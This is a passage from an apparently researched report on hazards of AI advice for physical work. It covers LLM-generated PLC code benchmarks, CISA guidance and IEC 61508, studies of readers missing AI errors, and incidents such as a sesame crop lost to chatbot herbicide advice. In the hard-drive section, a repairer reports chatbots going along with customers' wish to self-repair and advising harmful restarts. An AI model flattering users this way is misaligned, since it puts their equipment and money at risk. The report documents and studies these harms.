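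Another 65 tasks required new logic for an existing project. The researchers ran each program alongside a hidden reference program and compared the outputs. With their system, all of GPT-5.5's programs compiled, but they averaged only 65.4 out of 100 for matching outputs. The average for all seven models was 52.2. The comparison requires outputs to match exactly, so it may penalise a correct program that behaves slightly differently. The score also excludes alarm and fault outputs, although these matter most in an emergency.

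One task, based on a coking refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter had failed, with the failure taking priority. A program from Agents4PLC compiled, but its line for low flow came after its line for transmitter failure. If both conditions hold, the later line overrides the earlier one and the setpoint is 500. A failed transmitter can read as low flow, so the two conditions could easily occur together.

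Kim and colleagues judged programs by their effect on simulated equipment. The 100 tasks involve moving machinery and handling workpieces, and the simulated plant responds to the program at each scan, much as the simulated tanks did in the firmware tests. Each of six models wrote three programs per task, without tools or a chance to correct them. Running the programs under different conditions gave 1,419 cases per model. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

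| Model | Cases that could run | Task completed | Completed with no safety violation | Violations, among cases that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 63% | 62% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 61% | 57% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 53% | 48% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 49% | 46% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65% | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 2% | 2% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium tasks but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard tasks on moving machinery, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule, such as one against a prohibited movement or two conflicting commands at once. Those tasks also have far more signals, 128 on average compared with 9 in the easy ones, so shared equipment may not be the only difficulty.

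Kim and colleagues illustrate a typical fault with a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, and nothing in the code looks wrong. The program should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip.

Adding automatic checks did not reliably help. Kim and colleagues adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC to their tasks, all with GPT-5.5, and none clearly beat GPT-5.5 on its own. SemaPLC completed 55% of cases, compared with 61% in the matching run without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This conflicts with Tu and colleagues' results. The conflict may be partly because Tu's team designed their system for existing projects, which these tasks lack, and because Kim's team had to modify all four systems.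 But Tu and colleagues were testing their own product, so the independent result deserves at least as much weight for new programs.

The two studies also show why compilation rates are hard to compare. MATIEC, the open-source compiler that Fakih and colleagues used, rejected 979 of the 2,200 programs in Kim and colleagues' study. The simulator accepted many of those rejected programs, which account for roughly 2,300 of its runs. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, so a program that succeeds in the simulation still needs testing on the machine.

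### Official guidance and safety standards

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, including PLCs.

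The agencies warn that hallucinations could give operators false information and lead to unsafe conditions or damaged equipment. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They say people remain responsible for functional safety and advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Where AI changes control logic directly, the plant should have safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that prompt someone to intervene, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

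CISA and its partners recommend that plants have two fail-safes: a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and limits that trigger the return when the AI performs badly. Plants should add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures. They should begin testing on separate equipment before anything reaches production.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and most of it concerns AI that runs as part of a plant rather than an engineer who asks a chatbot for a PLC program and loads it by hand. The closest advice for that engineer is to put AI recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies also caution against giving sensitive data, including logic diagrams and safety information, to externally hosted models, which makes it harder to give a model the plant documents it needs.

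Safety standards apply more directly to generated code. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, classifies software tools by the harm their errors can do. In the 2010 edition, a plain text editor is in class T1 because it generates nothing that ends up in the running program. A test tool is in T2 because its errors can hide a defect but can't create one. A compiler is in T3 because its output contributes to the running program. Tools in T2 and T3 need documentation that defines their behaviour and an assessment of how they might fail. For a T3 tool, the developer also needs either evidence that it conforms to that documentation or measures to control the effects of its failures.

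By these definitions, a language model that writes control code for a safety function belongs in T3, and one that only writes the tests belongs in T2. Evidence of conformity would be hard to produce because the model can give different answers to the same question and the provider may replace it. It is more practical to control the model's failures by treating its code as unverified and putting it through the full review and testing that the standard requires of any safety software. This may reduce the time spent typing code, but it does not shorten verification.

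### When assistance is worth the risk

Tu and colleagues report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in several internal projects. The figure comes from the companies that built the system, and they describe no comparison group, but a large saving is plausible for routine code. The vendor's compiler catches foreign functions with almost no effort, but running the code catches more errors. When Tu and colleagues added tests on a running controller for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of programs that compiled barely changed, but the score for correct outputs rose from 43.7 to 54.1. Their system also discards all earlier test results whenever the code changes, which would help with human-written code too.

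The case against using a model to program controllers is strongest when it writes both the program and the properties used to check it, because both can contain the same mistake. An engineer who knows the equipment can reduce this risk by writing the properties, or at least by checking each one against the manual and the machine. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that works with information about the specific plant and leaves the engineer in control of every step with real-world effects. Human control belongs at those steps, but it protects the plant only if the engineer notices the error.

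Independent hardware can limit the damage from a faulty program. If a float switch cuts the heater's power whenever the water is low, the faulty program above becomes a nuisance instead of a fire risk. Generated code is easiest to justify on equipment with such protection, for jobs that one engineer can fully understand and test. Using it for the protective function itself is hardest to justify, because a missing condition may go unnoticed until the tank runs dry.

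## Whether readers notice wrong technical answers

In experiments with programmers and with people looking up medical facts, readers missed on average between 39% and 67% of the AI's errors. Nobody in these experiments was working on a physical device, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often people miss errors when working on hardware.

### ChatGPT on Stack Overflow

The best-known study is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues from Purdue University. They gave 517 questions from the programming forum to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, drawing similar numbers from the most viewed tenth, the middle and the least viewed tenth of the forum's questions. Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources. The labelling took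 about 216 hours.

Overall, 52% of the answers contained at least one error, and the share was higher for less popular questions.

| Questions | Average views | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed 10% | 28,750 | 45% |
| Middle | 905 | 54% |
| Least viewed 10% | 42 | 58% |

ChatGPT also did worse on questions posted after its release in November 2022, with errors in 58% of answers compared with 47% for older questions. Kabir and colleagues attribute both differences to how much the training data contained about each topic. The results on cloud functions agree, though the failure rate there rose far more steeply as functions became rarer. View counts are a cruder measure of documentation, because a little-read question can still be about a very common language.

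Among the wrong answers, 54% were based on a misunderstanding of the question, 36% contained an untrue statement, 28% contained faulty code and 12% misused a term, with some containing more than one kind of error. The untrue statements included invented links and claims that a function solved a problem when it didn't. Looking up facts doesn't reveal misunderstandings, the most common kind of error. One user asked why the upload area on a web page didn't work. ChatGPT suggested checking the file's path and other settings, but the upload field only needed an identifier.

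### Twelve programmers with a search engine

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format and in random order. They could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question. They had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each.

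In one study, participants failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. If they had chosen without regard to correctness, about 63% of those answers would have been wrong, so their preference was no sign that an answer was correct. The study had few participants and questions, so the true rates could be quite different.

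Labelling the answers as AI-written might not have helped much, since participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time. Seven of the 12 participants said they missed errors because the answers were thorough and seemed logical. Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when checking meant running the code or reading long documentation. Firmware may have to be tested on the device it could damage.

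The researchers also compared the language of 2,000 pairs of human and AI answers and found that the human answers included warnings about side effects more often. A reader who sees no warning beside an irreversible command has less reason to look for one.

Errors are still common in models newer than GPT-3.5. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined Claude's replies to 678 instructions during one project to build a tool for decoding a largely undocumented Apple data format. Between 22% and 23% of the replies contained a factual error. About 6% of simple factual statements were wrong, compared with roughly 10% of explanations and diagnoses. Two language models judged the replies, and a person who rechecked 400 of their verdicts agreed with at least 93% in every category. Replies during a long coding project differ from forum answers, so the drop from GPT-3.5's 52% to 23% doesn't reliably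 measure progress.

### Professionals and the errors they miss

More experienced readers don't necessarily do better. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition is false. The programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and decided whether the assertion was right.

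Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or skill in Python improved accuracy. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise cites earlier work in which both novices and experts struggled to find errors in AI-written code.

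The averages hide large differences between functions.

| Function | Rejected the wrong assertion | Accepted the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 92% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 77% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 18% |

The 82% for `match_parens` overstates how well participants could tell wrong assertions from correct ones, because they rejected most of the correct ones too. They could tell them apart for `any_int`. Its wrong assertion left out a requirement stated in the function's description, that all the numbers must be integers, so anyone who compared the two line by line could find the omission. The wrong assertion for `common` failed only when a list contained the same value twice, and readers had to think of that case themselves.

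Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning on 50 judgements. They relied at least partly on intuition for 12 and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Careful comparison seems to work, but many people skip it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Of these, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, while 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

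Explanations did not remove the need for checking. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, adding a comment that described the assertion did not improve readers' accuracy. Comments that left out a condition led to more mistakes than complete comments did, and made readers more confident than no comment. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the study measured people's judgement, which a newer model would not necessarily improve.

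### What the reader can tell from the text

A model's own probabilities often give some indication of which answers are wrong, but readers normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers lose by not seeing those probabilities. They showed 301 people answers with explanations and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

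The table compares the readers with the models. It shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one when people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at spotting the model's mistakes. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at spotting mistakes in it.

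In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, with a median of 9 words. Readers trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest. The length of the reasoning given for each register in a start-up sequence is therefore no reason to trust the sequence more.

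### Stating uncertainty

If readers can't tell when a model is uncertain, its answers could include a hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

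| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct | Reported searching the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

(The group without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% shows how often people reached the same answer on their own.)

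The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nearly nine points. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People accepted 67% of the wrong answers when the AI didn't hedge, and those in the first-person group still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that carried a hedge. People with no AI did best overall, but the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often for an assistant.

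In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people similar questions but showed them GPT-4o mini's own uncertainty estimates. No version of the display improved accuracy. Colouring individual words by their uncertainty raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Giving a score for each step of the reasoning cut the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and reduced web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. Some people seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. An assistant that put a confidence score beside each register value might similarly lead engineers to open the datasheet less often.

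*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when models were prompted to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

Readers who are accurately warned that an answer may be wrong still need somewhere to look up the right one. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better at judging which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

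### Checking without documentation

When documentation is scarce, most of the ways these readers caught errors are unavailable. Kabir's participants searched for unfamiliar terms, read manuals and compared two answers. The programmers who spotted the faulty `any_int` assertion had a reliable description of the function. Someone with an obscure motor driver may have no second source, or only the manual for a similar part. Asking another model is a weak substitute because models can make the same mistakes. Five models, for example, invented the same 104 package names.

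A link to a source can make readers trust a wrong answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also one in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer only weakly. If the link leads to a related chip's datasheet, the reader has to know how the two chips differ to notice the error.

Help from other people may also become harder to find. freeflyer recovered the locked board because a forum member knew the right sequence. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that traditional help channels have become less active as developers turn to AI. The few hundred users of a device could lose their only public source of advice if one active forum member left.

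Readers can then judge only whether an answer looks right. Hallucinated names tend to look right because they follow naming conventions the reader has learned. Readers can't judge a bare address this way.

Reasoning errors are a little easier to catch without a manual, because a reader can redo a calculation or trace a program's logic. Advice that is generally correct but unsafe for the user's equipment is the hardest to catch, because a manual may confirm it, as in the ESP32 flash-voltage example.

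### When a better model lets more errors through

The share of answers that mislead readers is the share that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong answers that readers miss. For ChatGPT in 2023, this was 52% × 39%, or about one answer in five. With Leith's error rate of 23%, it would be about one in eleven if readers missed the same share of wrong answers.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. It increases m, and if accuracy encourages it, a better model can leave more errors unnoticed. This happens when m rises by a larger factor than e falls:

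m₂/m₁ > e₁/e₂

Here 1 stands for the older model and 2 for the newer one. Readers who missed 39% of ChatGPT's errors would be misled more often by the newer model only if they missed more than 89% of its errors. A model that is wrong less than 20% of the time would mislead them less often than ChatGPT did, even if they stopped checking and missed every error.

Careful readers have more to lose. Suppose an engineer catches 90% of errors by checking every answer against the datasheet, and that the older model is wrong 10% of the time and the newer one 4%.

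| Model | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Answers checked | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | All | 10 |
| Newer | 40 | All | 4 |
| Newer | 40 | Half | 22 |
| Newer | 40 | None | 40 |

The engineer misses more errors with the newer model than with the older one if they check fewer than five in six of its answers. The drop in checking is an assumption. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, web searches fell from 92.9% to 19.1% when people had AI answers. This shows that having an answer reduces checking, but it does not show that a more accurate answer reduces it further.

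If the documentation is so poor that checking catches only 30% of errors, the reversal can't happen with these error rates. Per 1,000 answers, the engineer would miss 70 errors with the older model and at most 40 with the newer one, however little they check. Even with full checking, they would miss 28 of the newer model's errors, nearly three times as many as the careful engineer missed with the older model and a good datasheet.

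A more likely problem is that the model improves mainly on popular hardware, where a good record is a poor reason to check its other answers less. Suppose it is still wrong 30% of the time about a rarely discussed chip that has a good datasheet. An engineer who checks everything would miss 30 errors in 1,000 answers about that chip. If months of correct answers about common boards lead the engineer to check only half, the number rises to 165.

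## People who took AI advice to machines, wiring and crops

A few people have publicly described what happened when they, or someone they know, got bad advice from an AI about machines, wiring or crops. The worst recorded loss is a farmer's sesame crop in China. Most of the other cases are smaller and rest on one person's account. The most technical of these concerns a drone's controller settings, and nobody applied the advice.

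### New settings for a 10-inch drone

ArduPilot is open-source software that flies drones and model planes. In *ChatGPT for settings*, a thread on its forum, a contributor who helps owners tune their aircraft describes a client who gave ChatGPT the logs of a few flights by a light quadcopter with 10-inch propellers and powerful motors. ChatGPT recommended cutting its angular acceleration from about 300K to 80K and raising its controller gains from about 0.05/0.002 to 0.12/0.007. The contributor thought these changes could have burned out the motors and made the quadcopter so sluggish that it would probably have hit something.

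A quadcopter rolls by speeding up the motors on one side. Many times a second, the controller compares the roll rate it wants with the rate its gyroscope measures. The difference is the error, e, and the correction it sends to the motors is

correction = P × e + I × (accumulated e) + D × (rate of change of e)

The proportional gain, P, sets how strongly the controller reacts to the size of the error. The derivative gain, D, sets how strongly it reacts to the speed at which the error changes, which damps the movement and prevents overshoot. The two numbers in the post are unlabeled, but they fit the usual sizes of P and D in ArduPilot. If so, ChatGPT's advice would have multiplied P by 2.4 and D by 3.5.

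Raising D is risky because vibration changes quickly even when it is small. If the error oscillates f times a second with amplitude A, its rate of change peaks at 2πfA. With the working gains, the D term reaches about 0.013A at one oscillation a second, a quarter of the P term's 0.05A. At 100 oscillations a second, it reaches 1.26A, 25 times the P term. With ChatGPT's value, it would reach 4.4A. Filters remove some of this, but with the same filters the D term would still be 3.5 times as large as with the working gain.

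The motors then have to speed up and slow down constantly. According to PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)*, written for another open-source autopilot, too much D amplifies noise and makes the motors twitchy and possibly hot. Oscar Liang's *Why does excessive D Gain cause oscillations and motor overheat?* adds that the resulting oscillation can feed back into the gyroscope and make it worse. In a simple model where the rapid part of the motor current also rises 3.5 times, it produces about 12 times as much heat in the windings, because heat rises with the square of the current.

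ArduPilot's *Manual tuning of Roll and Pitch* tells pilots to raise D in steps of 50% until they see oscillation, then reduce it. Three such steps multiply D by about 3.4. ChatGPT's advice would have multiplied it by slightly more than that in a single change, with no intermediate test flight.

The acceleration figure limits how fast the craft changes its roll rate when the pilot moves the stick. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* gives the unit as centidegrees per second squared, so 300K is 3,000 degrees per second squared and 80K is 800. At 80K, the craft would need 0.45 seconds to reach a roll rate of 360 degrees per second, compared with 0.12 at 300K. Tilting by 30 degrees and stopping there would take at least 0.39 seconds instead of 0.20.

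| Setting | Working value | ChatGPT's value | Range in ArduPilot's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum roll acceleration | About 300,000 | 80,000 | 0–180,000 |
| P gain | About 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01–0.5 |
| D gain | About 0.002 | 0.007 | 0–0.05 |

All three of ChatGPT's values are within the documented ranges, but the acceleration that worked on this craft is outside its range. A program that checked settings against those ranges would have accepted the bad advice and rejected the acceleration that worked.

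The higher gains in ChatGPT's advice were more dangerous than the lower acceleration, which is not alarming by itself. ArduPilot's *Setting the Aircraft Up for Tuning* recommends starting at 1,100 degrees per second squared with 10-inch propellers, much closer to ChatGPT's 800 than to the owner's 3,000. ArduPilot's *Setting the input shaping parameters* notes that most pilots will want to reduce the maximum that automatic tuning finds.

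Even those might suit another aircraft, since ArduPilot's default P is 0.135. ChatGPT may have moved an unusual craft's settings towards typical values, although the D it suggested was well above typical. By the contributor's account, ChatGPT made a reasoning error, finding real features in the logs but misjudging their cause. Its answer was that the craft's rotation hardly depended on the pilot's commands, when the pilot had flown too gently for the logs to show much.

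Version 4.7.0 of the software renamed the acceleration setting and changed its units, which made the numbers 100 times smaller, so 80,000 became 800. The upgrade converts saved values automatically, but older forum posts still use the old numbers, and anyone who typed one into the new setting would enter a value 100 times too high. ArduPilot's *Copter-4.7.0 released!* also gives the old unit as centimetres per second squared, a unit of linear acceleration, although the setting controls rotation. Another official page contradicts it, so a model trained on both would have learned from conflicting information.

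A plane owner in the same forum thread had a better experience. They wanted to fly 82 kilometres, and report that AI answers included two settings they had not considered and a trick they would never have found. They posted part of a ChatGPT answer about a plane that overshot its turns. Its first suggestion was to reduce one navigation setting from 20 to 17, and it included a question about whether the plane overshot and then corrected smoothly or kept swinging from side to side. Small changes and questions like that give an owner a chance to notice a wrong diagnosis. Other members still urged the owner to get expert help, and the thread includes no measured gain in range.

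### Herbicide for a sesame field

Litchi News, a Chinese news service, first reported the sesame case, and 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reprints its report in full. A 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui province, had begun asking a chatbot about fertiliser and pesticides more than a year earlier. He doubted its answers at first, but they were mostly sound, and in time he followed them completely.

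On 10 July 2026, a farmer asked a chatbot about weeds in his rice, then about weeds and pests in his sesame, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. When he added that he wanted to spray from a drone, the chatbot produced a complete plan for the field that combined two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, with two insecticides. The sesame began to die the next day, faster than the weeds. Chinese media put the loss at about 150,000 yuan.

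Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, and a local pesticide dealer told Litchi News that farmers must not use the chemical on it. An agricultural technician explained that farmers can use it around some other crops, but only if they aim at the weeds. Spraying the whole field, as a drone does, kills the crop.

The recommendation was a hallucination, since it was false for anyone who grew sesame, not only for Wu, and Wu had named the crop and the spraying method. Why it happened is less clear. When Wu later asked what had gone wrong, the chatbot named fomesafen as the cause. It may therefore have had access to the relevant fact all along and failed to apply it, although the later question contained a strong hint.

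Weed control in sesame is also poorly documented. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Status and suggestions for weed control in sesame fields in China*, counted 86 weed species but only 15 herbicides in use, and blamed the difficulty of weed control on weak research and a severe shortage of suitable products. In pot experiments for another Chinese study, *Screening and Safety Evaluation of Post-emergence Herbicides*, only two of 17 broadleaf herbicides were reasonably safe for sesame. One of the two, isoproturon, still spotted and stunted the plants in the field before they recovered. A model that reasons from better-documented crops, where several broadleaf herbicides are safe, will usually be wrong about sesame.

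Wu had stopped checking after a run of good answers, as had the engineer whose model was right about common boards. A notice in small print at the top of the chat screen said that AI output may be wrong and that users should verify it, but he had never noticed it. He told the reporter that one sentence of caution in the plan itself would have prevented the loss. That is plausible, but people in experiments accepted many wrong answers even when the answers began with a hedge.

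The farmer could have checked the chatbot's advice by phone. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) points readers to 12316, Anhui's farm advice line, where technicians answer questions about pesticides, and to township stations that send someone to look at the field. It also identifies the chatbot as Doubao, though most other accounts don't name it.

### A plug that the customer may not replace

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, has a chatbot that helps customers find products and gives advice on home repairs. Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025) describes a customer in Queensland who asked how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The chatbot gave six steps, but Inside Retail reports that only a licensed electrician may legally do this work in Queensland.

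Inside Retail does not identify any mistake in the steps, which may have been technically correct. In a place without that rule, the same answer might be lawful and useful. The problem was that the answer didn't take into account who was asking and where. As with the ESP32 voltage command, checking the steps against a guide would not have revealed this.

Nobody reported an injury or said that the customer had carried out the steps. Bunnings acknowledged the reports and said it would refer questions about electrical, plumbing and other licensed work to qualified tradespeople. It also put a notice above the chat box. The referral is the stronger measure, because a customer can overlook a notice, as Wu did.

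### A printer, some hard drives and a car

A 3D printer melts plastic and lays it down in layers on a heated plate. In December 2025, a user named hyiger described a test of ChatGPT on the forum of the printer maker Prusa, in a thread titled *ChatGPT thinks you are stupid*. The test involved a long polycarbonate part, a shape that warps easily. The user had already printed it almost perfectly, after using up a $50 roll of plastic on failures, and wanted to know whether ChatGPT could have prevented them.

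hyiger gave ChatGPT the part's design and a detailed description of the printer and plastic, then used its settings exactly, but the print warped in the centre. ChatGPT then suggested lowering the plate's temperature over the first six layers, which fixed the warping in the centre, but an edge curled up. The slower flow of plastic that ChatGPT recommended also lengthened the print from an hour and a half to five hours.

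ChatGPT then recommended adding small discs to hold the part down. hyiger asked whether so much grip might pull the plate off the magnets that hold it. ChatGPT replied that the magnets would be stronger because the plate was now cooler. The plate warped "like a potato chip". Magnets do generally hold better when cooler, but ChatGPT concluded that they would hold well enough without working out how hard the shrinking plastic would pull. hyiger does not mention whether the plate became flat again, so it is unclear whether the damage was permanent.

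After getting a successful print, hyiger ran a further test by uploading the settings that had worked, telling ChatGPT that they had failed, and asking what was wrong. ChatGPT proposed many changes, most of which would have made the print worse. hyiger thought a beginner who followed the advice would probably have given up. Similarly, in troubleshooting generally, a user who reports a fault in the wrong place gets a plausible explanation for it.

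The same thread includes evidence in ChatGPT's favour. hyiger liked the idea of lowering the temperature in stages and planned to use it again. Bryan Leister, a newcomer, found ChatGPT good at working out from photographs why a print had failed. He credited it with faster progress and fewer failures, but would not trust it with a complete setup.

For *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked German computer repair shops how often they saw customers who had followed a chatbot's wrong instructions. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen none, but Alexey Lavrov, a repairer in Munich, had seen several. Chatbots had encouraged these customers to run tests on a damaged hard drive and restart it repeatedly, which can make the damage worse.

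Restarting and testing are sensible first steps for many computer problems, but they are harmful when a drive is physically failing because every attempt runs the damaged parts again. The owners could not easily tell that the advice was unsafe for their devices. According to Lavrov, chatbots give such advice because they go along with a customer's wish to fix the problem alone, even when that is impossible.

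The evidence on cars is much weaker. The Autopian's *Here’s Why You Shouldn’t Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* retells a TikTok video by the owner of a 2020 Chevrolet Tahoe. The car would not start the day after her husband replaced a sun visor. An AI told them that disturbing the wiring can stop the car's electronic modules from working, so her husband disconnected the battery to reset them. Afterwards the car showed no sign of power.

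The Autopian's writer suspected an ordinary flat battery, which would explain both failures. The writer put the same problem to ChatGPT, which mentioned a drained battery but rated it unlikely. Nobody in the story tested the battery, and the owner had published no follow-up. The couple probably lost time because of the AI, but there is no good reason to think it damaged the car.

### What the reports can establish

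The table ranks the cases by how well the record links an AI's advice to physical damage. It includes freeflyer's locked board, still the clearest case involving a chip.

| Case | Who saw the AI's answer | Did anyone follow it? | Damage | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame field | Farmer and a reporter | Yes | Crop lost | False advice |
| Locked board | User | Yes | Board unusable until an expert helped | Wrong diagnosis, missing step |
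| 3D printer | User | Yes, as a test | Failed prints, warped plate | Faulty reasoning |
| Hard drives | Owners, sometimes the repairer | Yes | Possibly worse than before | Unsafe for that device |
| Chevrolet Tahoe | Owners | Yes | Cause unknown | Unclear |
| Extension cord | Customer; company acknowledged it | Not reported | None reported | Unlawful for that customer |
| Drone | Client | No | None | Wrong diagnosis |

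The last two cases rank low only as evidence of damage. The advice about the plug is among the best confirmed, because Bunnings accepted that its chatbot gave it. The drone account is second-hand, and the contributor published neither the logs nor the conversation, but its technical reasoning is sound and anyone can check it against ArduPilot's documentation.

Even the sesame case has less evidence behind it than its coverage suggests, because the dozen or so articles about it rest on one reporter's reading of one conversation. 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) and 凤凰网's article both reprint the Litchi News report. Asia Business Daily cites a Korean broadcaster that cited a British newspaper and Chinese media.

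Details also changed between reports. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that technicians inspected Wu's fields, but in the Litchi News report they only explain how the chemical works. If nobody inspected the fields, the evidence for the cause is the chemical's known effect and the timing. That evidence is still strong, because the plants died within a day of being sprayed with a chemical that would be expected to kill them. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* gives the correct area but calls fomesafen "flusulfasulfaether", so a reader checking the chemistry would find nothing under that name.

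OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, makes the field six times too large. The field measured 150 mu, a Chinese unit, which is 10 hectares or about 25 acres. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". The error matters because researchers use such collections to count and compare harms.

None of these sources gives a rate of harm per question. Ten ruined hard drives could come from a hundred questions or a million, and nobody has counted the questions. People whose repair succeeded have no reason to visit a repair shop or call a reporter. Others may break something and never mention the chatbot, or never realise that its advice was to blame. Kayser-Bril notes that his own examples could be a handful of disasters picked from many helpful answers.

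Accounts from three repair shops don't settle the question either. Lavrov, the only one of the three who had seen cases, sometimes asks customers to show him their chatbot conversations before he starts work. The other two shops may have had fewer customers who had used a chatbot, or may not have asked. If many shops asked every customer, their answers would show what share of botched repairs involved a chatbot. To measure the risk of asking a chatbot, researchers would also have to follow people from the moment they ask, including those whose repairs go well.

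### Who answers for the damage

Wu complained to the chatbot's provider. Customer service replied that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. It recorded his loss and promised to find out which source was responsible. The provider had announced neither a finding nor compensation by 1 August, when 愛傳媒 published *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026).

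愛傳媒 also quotes a lawyer, Zhang Xin, who says the conduct of three parties could affect the outcome. The provider may not have given a full and prominent warning, the pesticide seller may not have explained which crops the product suits, and the farmer may not have read the label. Each of them could also have prevented the loss, and the seller and the label were the last checks before the farmer sprayed.

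Much may depend on whether the small print was prominent enough. Chinese rules from March 2025 require providers to label AI-generated content conspicuously, but 愛傳媒 questions whether a standard line at the top of a screen conveys the risk to an older user. A general warning also appears above every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help the reader tell which answers to doubt.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not negligent, and they can't exclude this liability in their terms of service. As adopted, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

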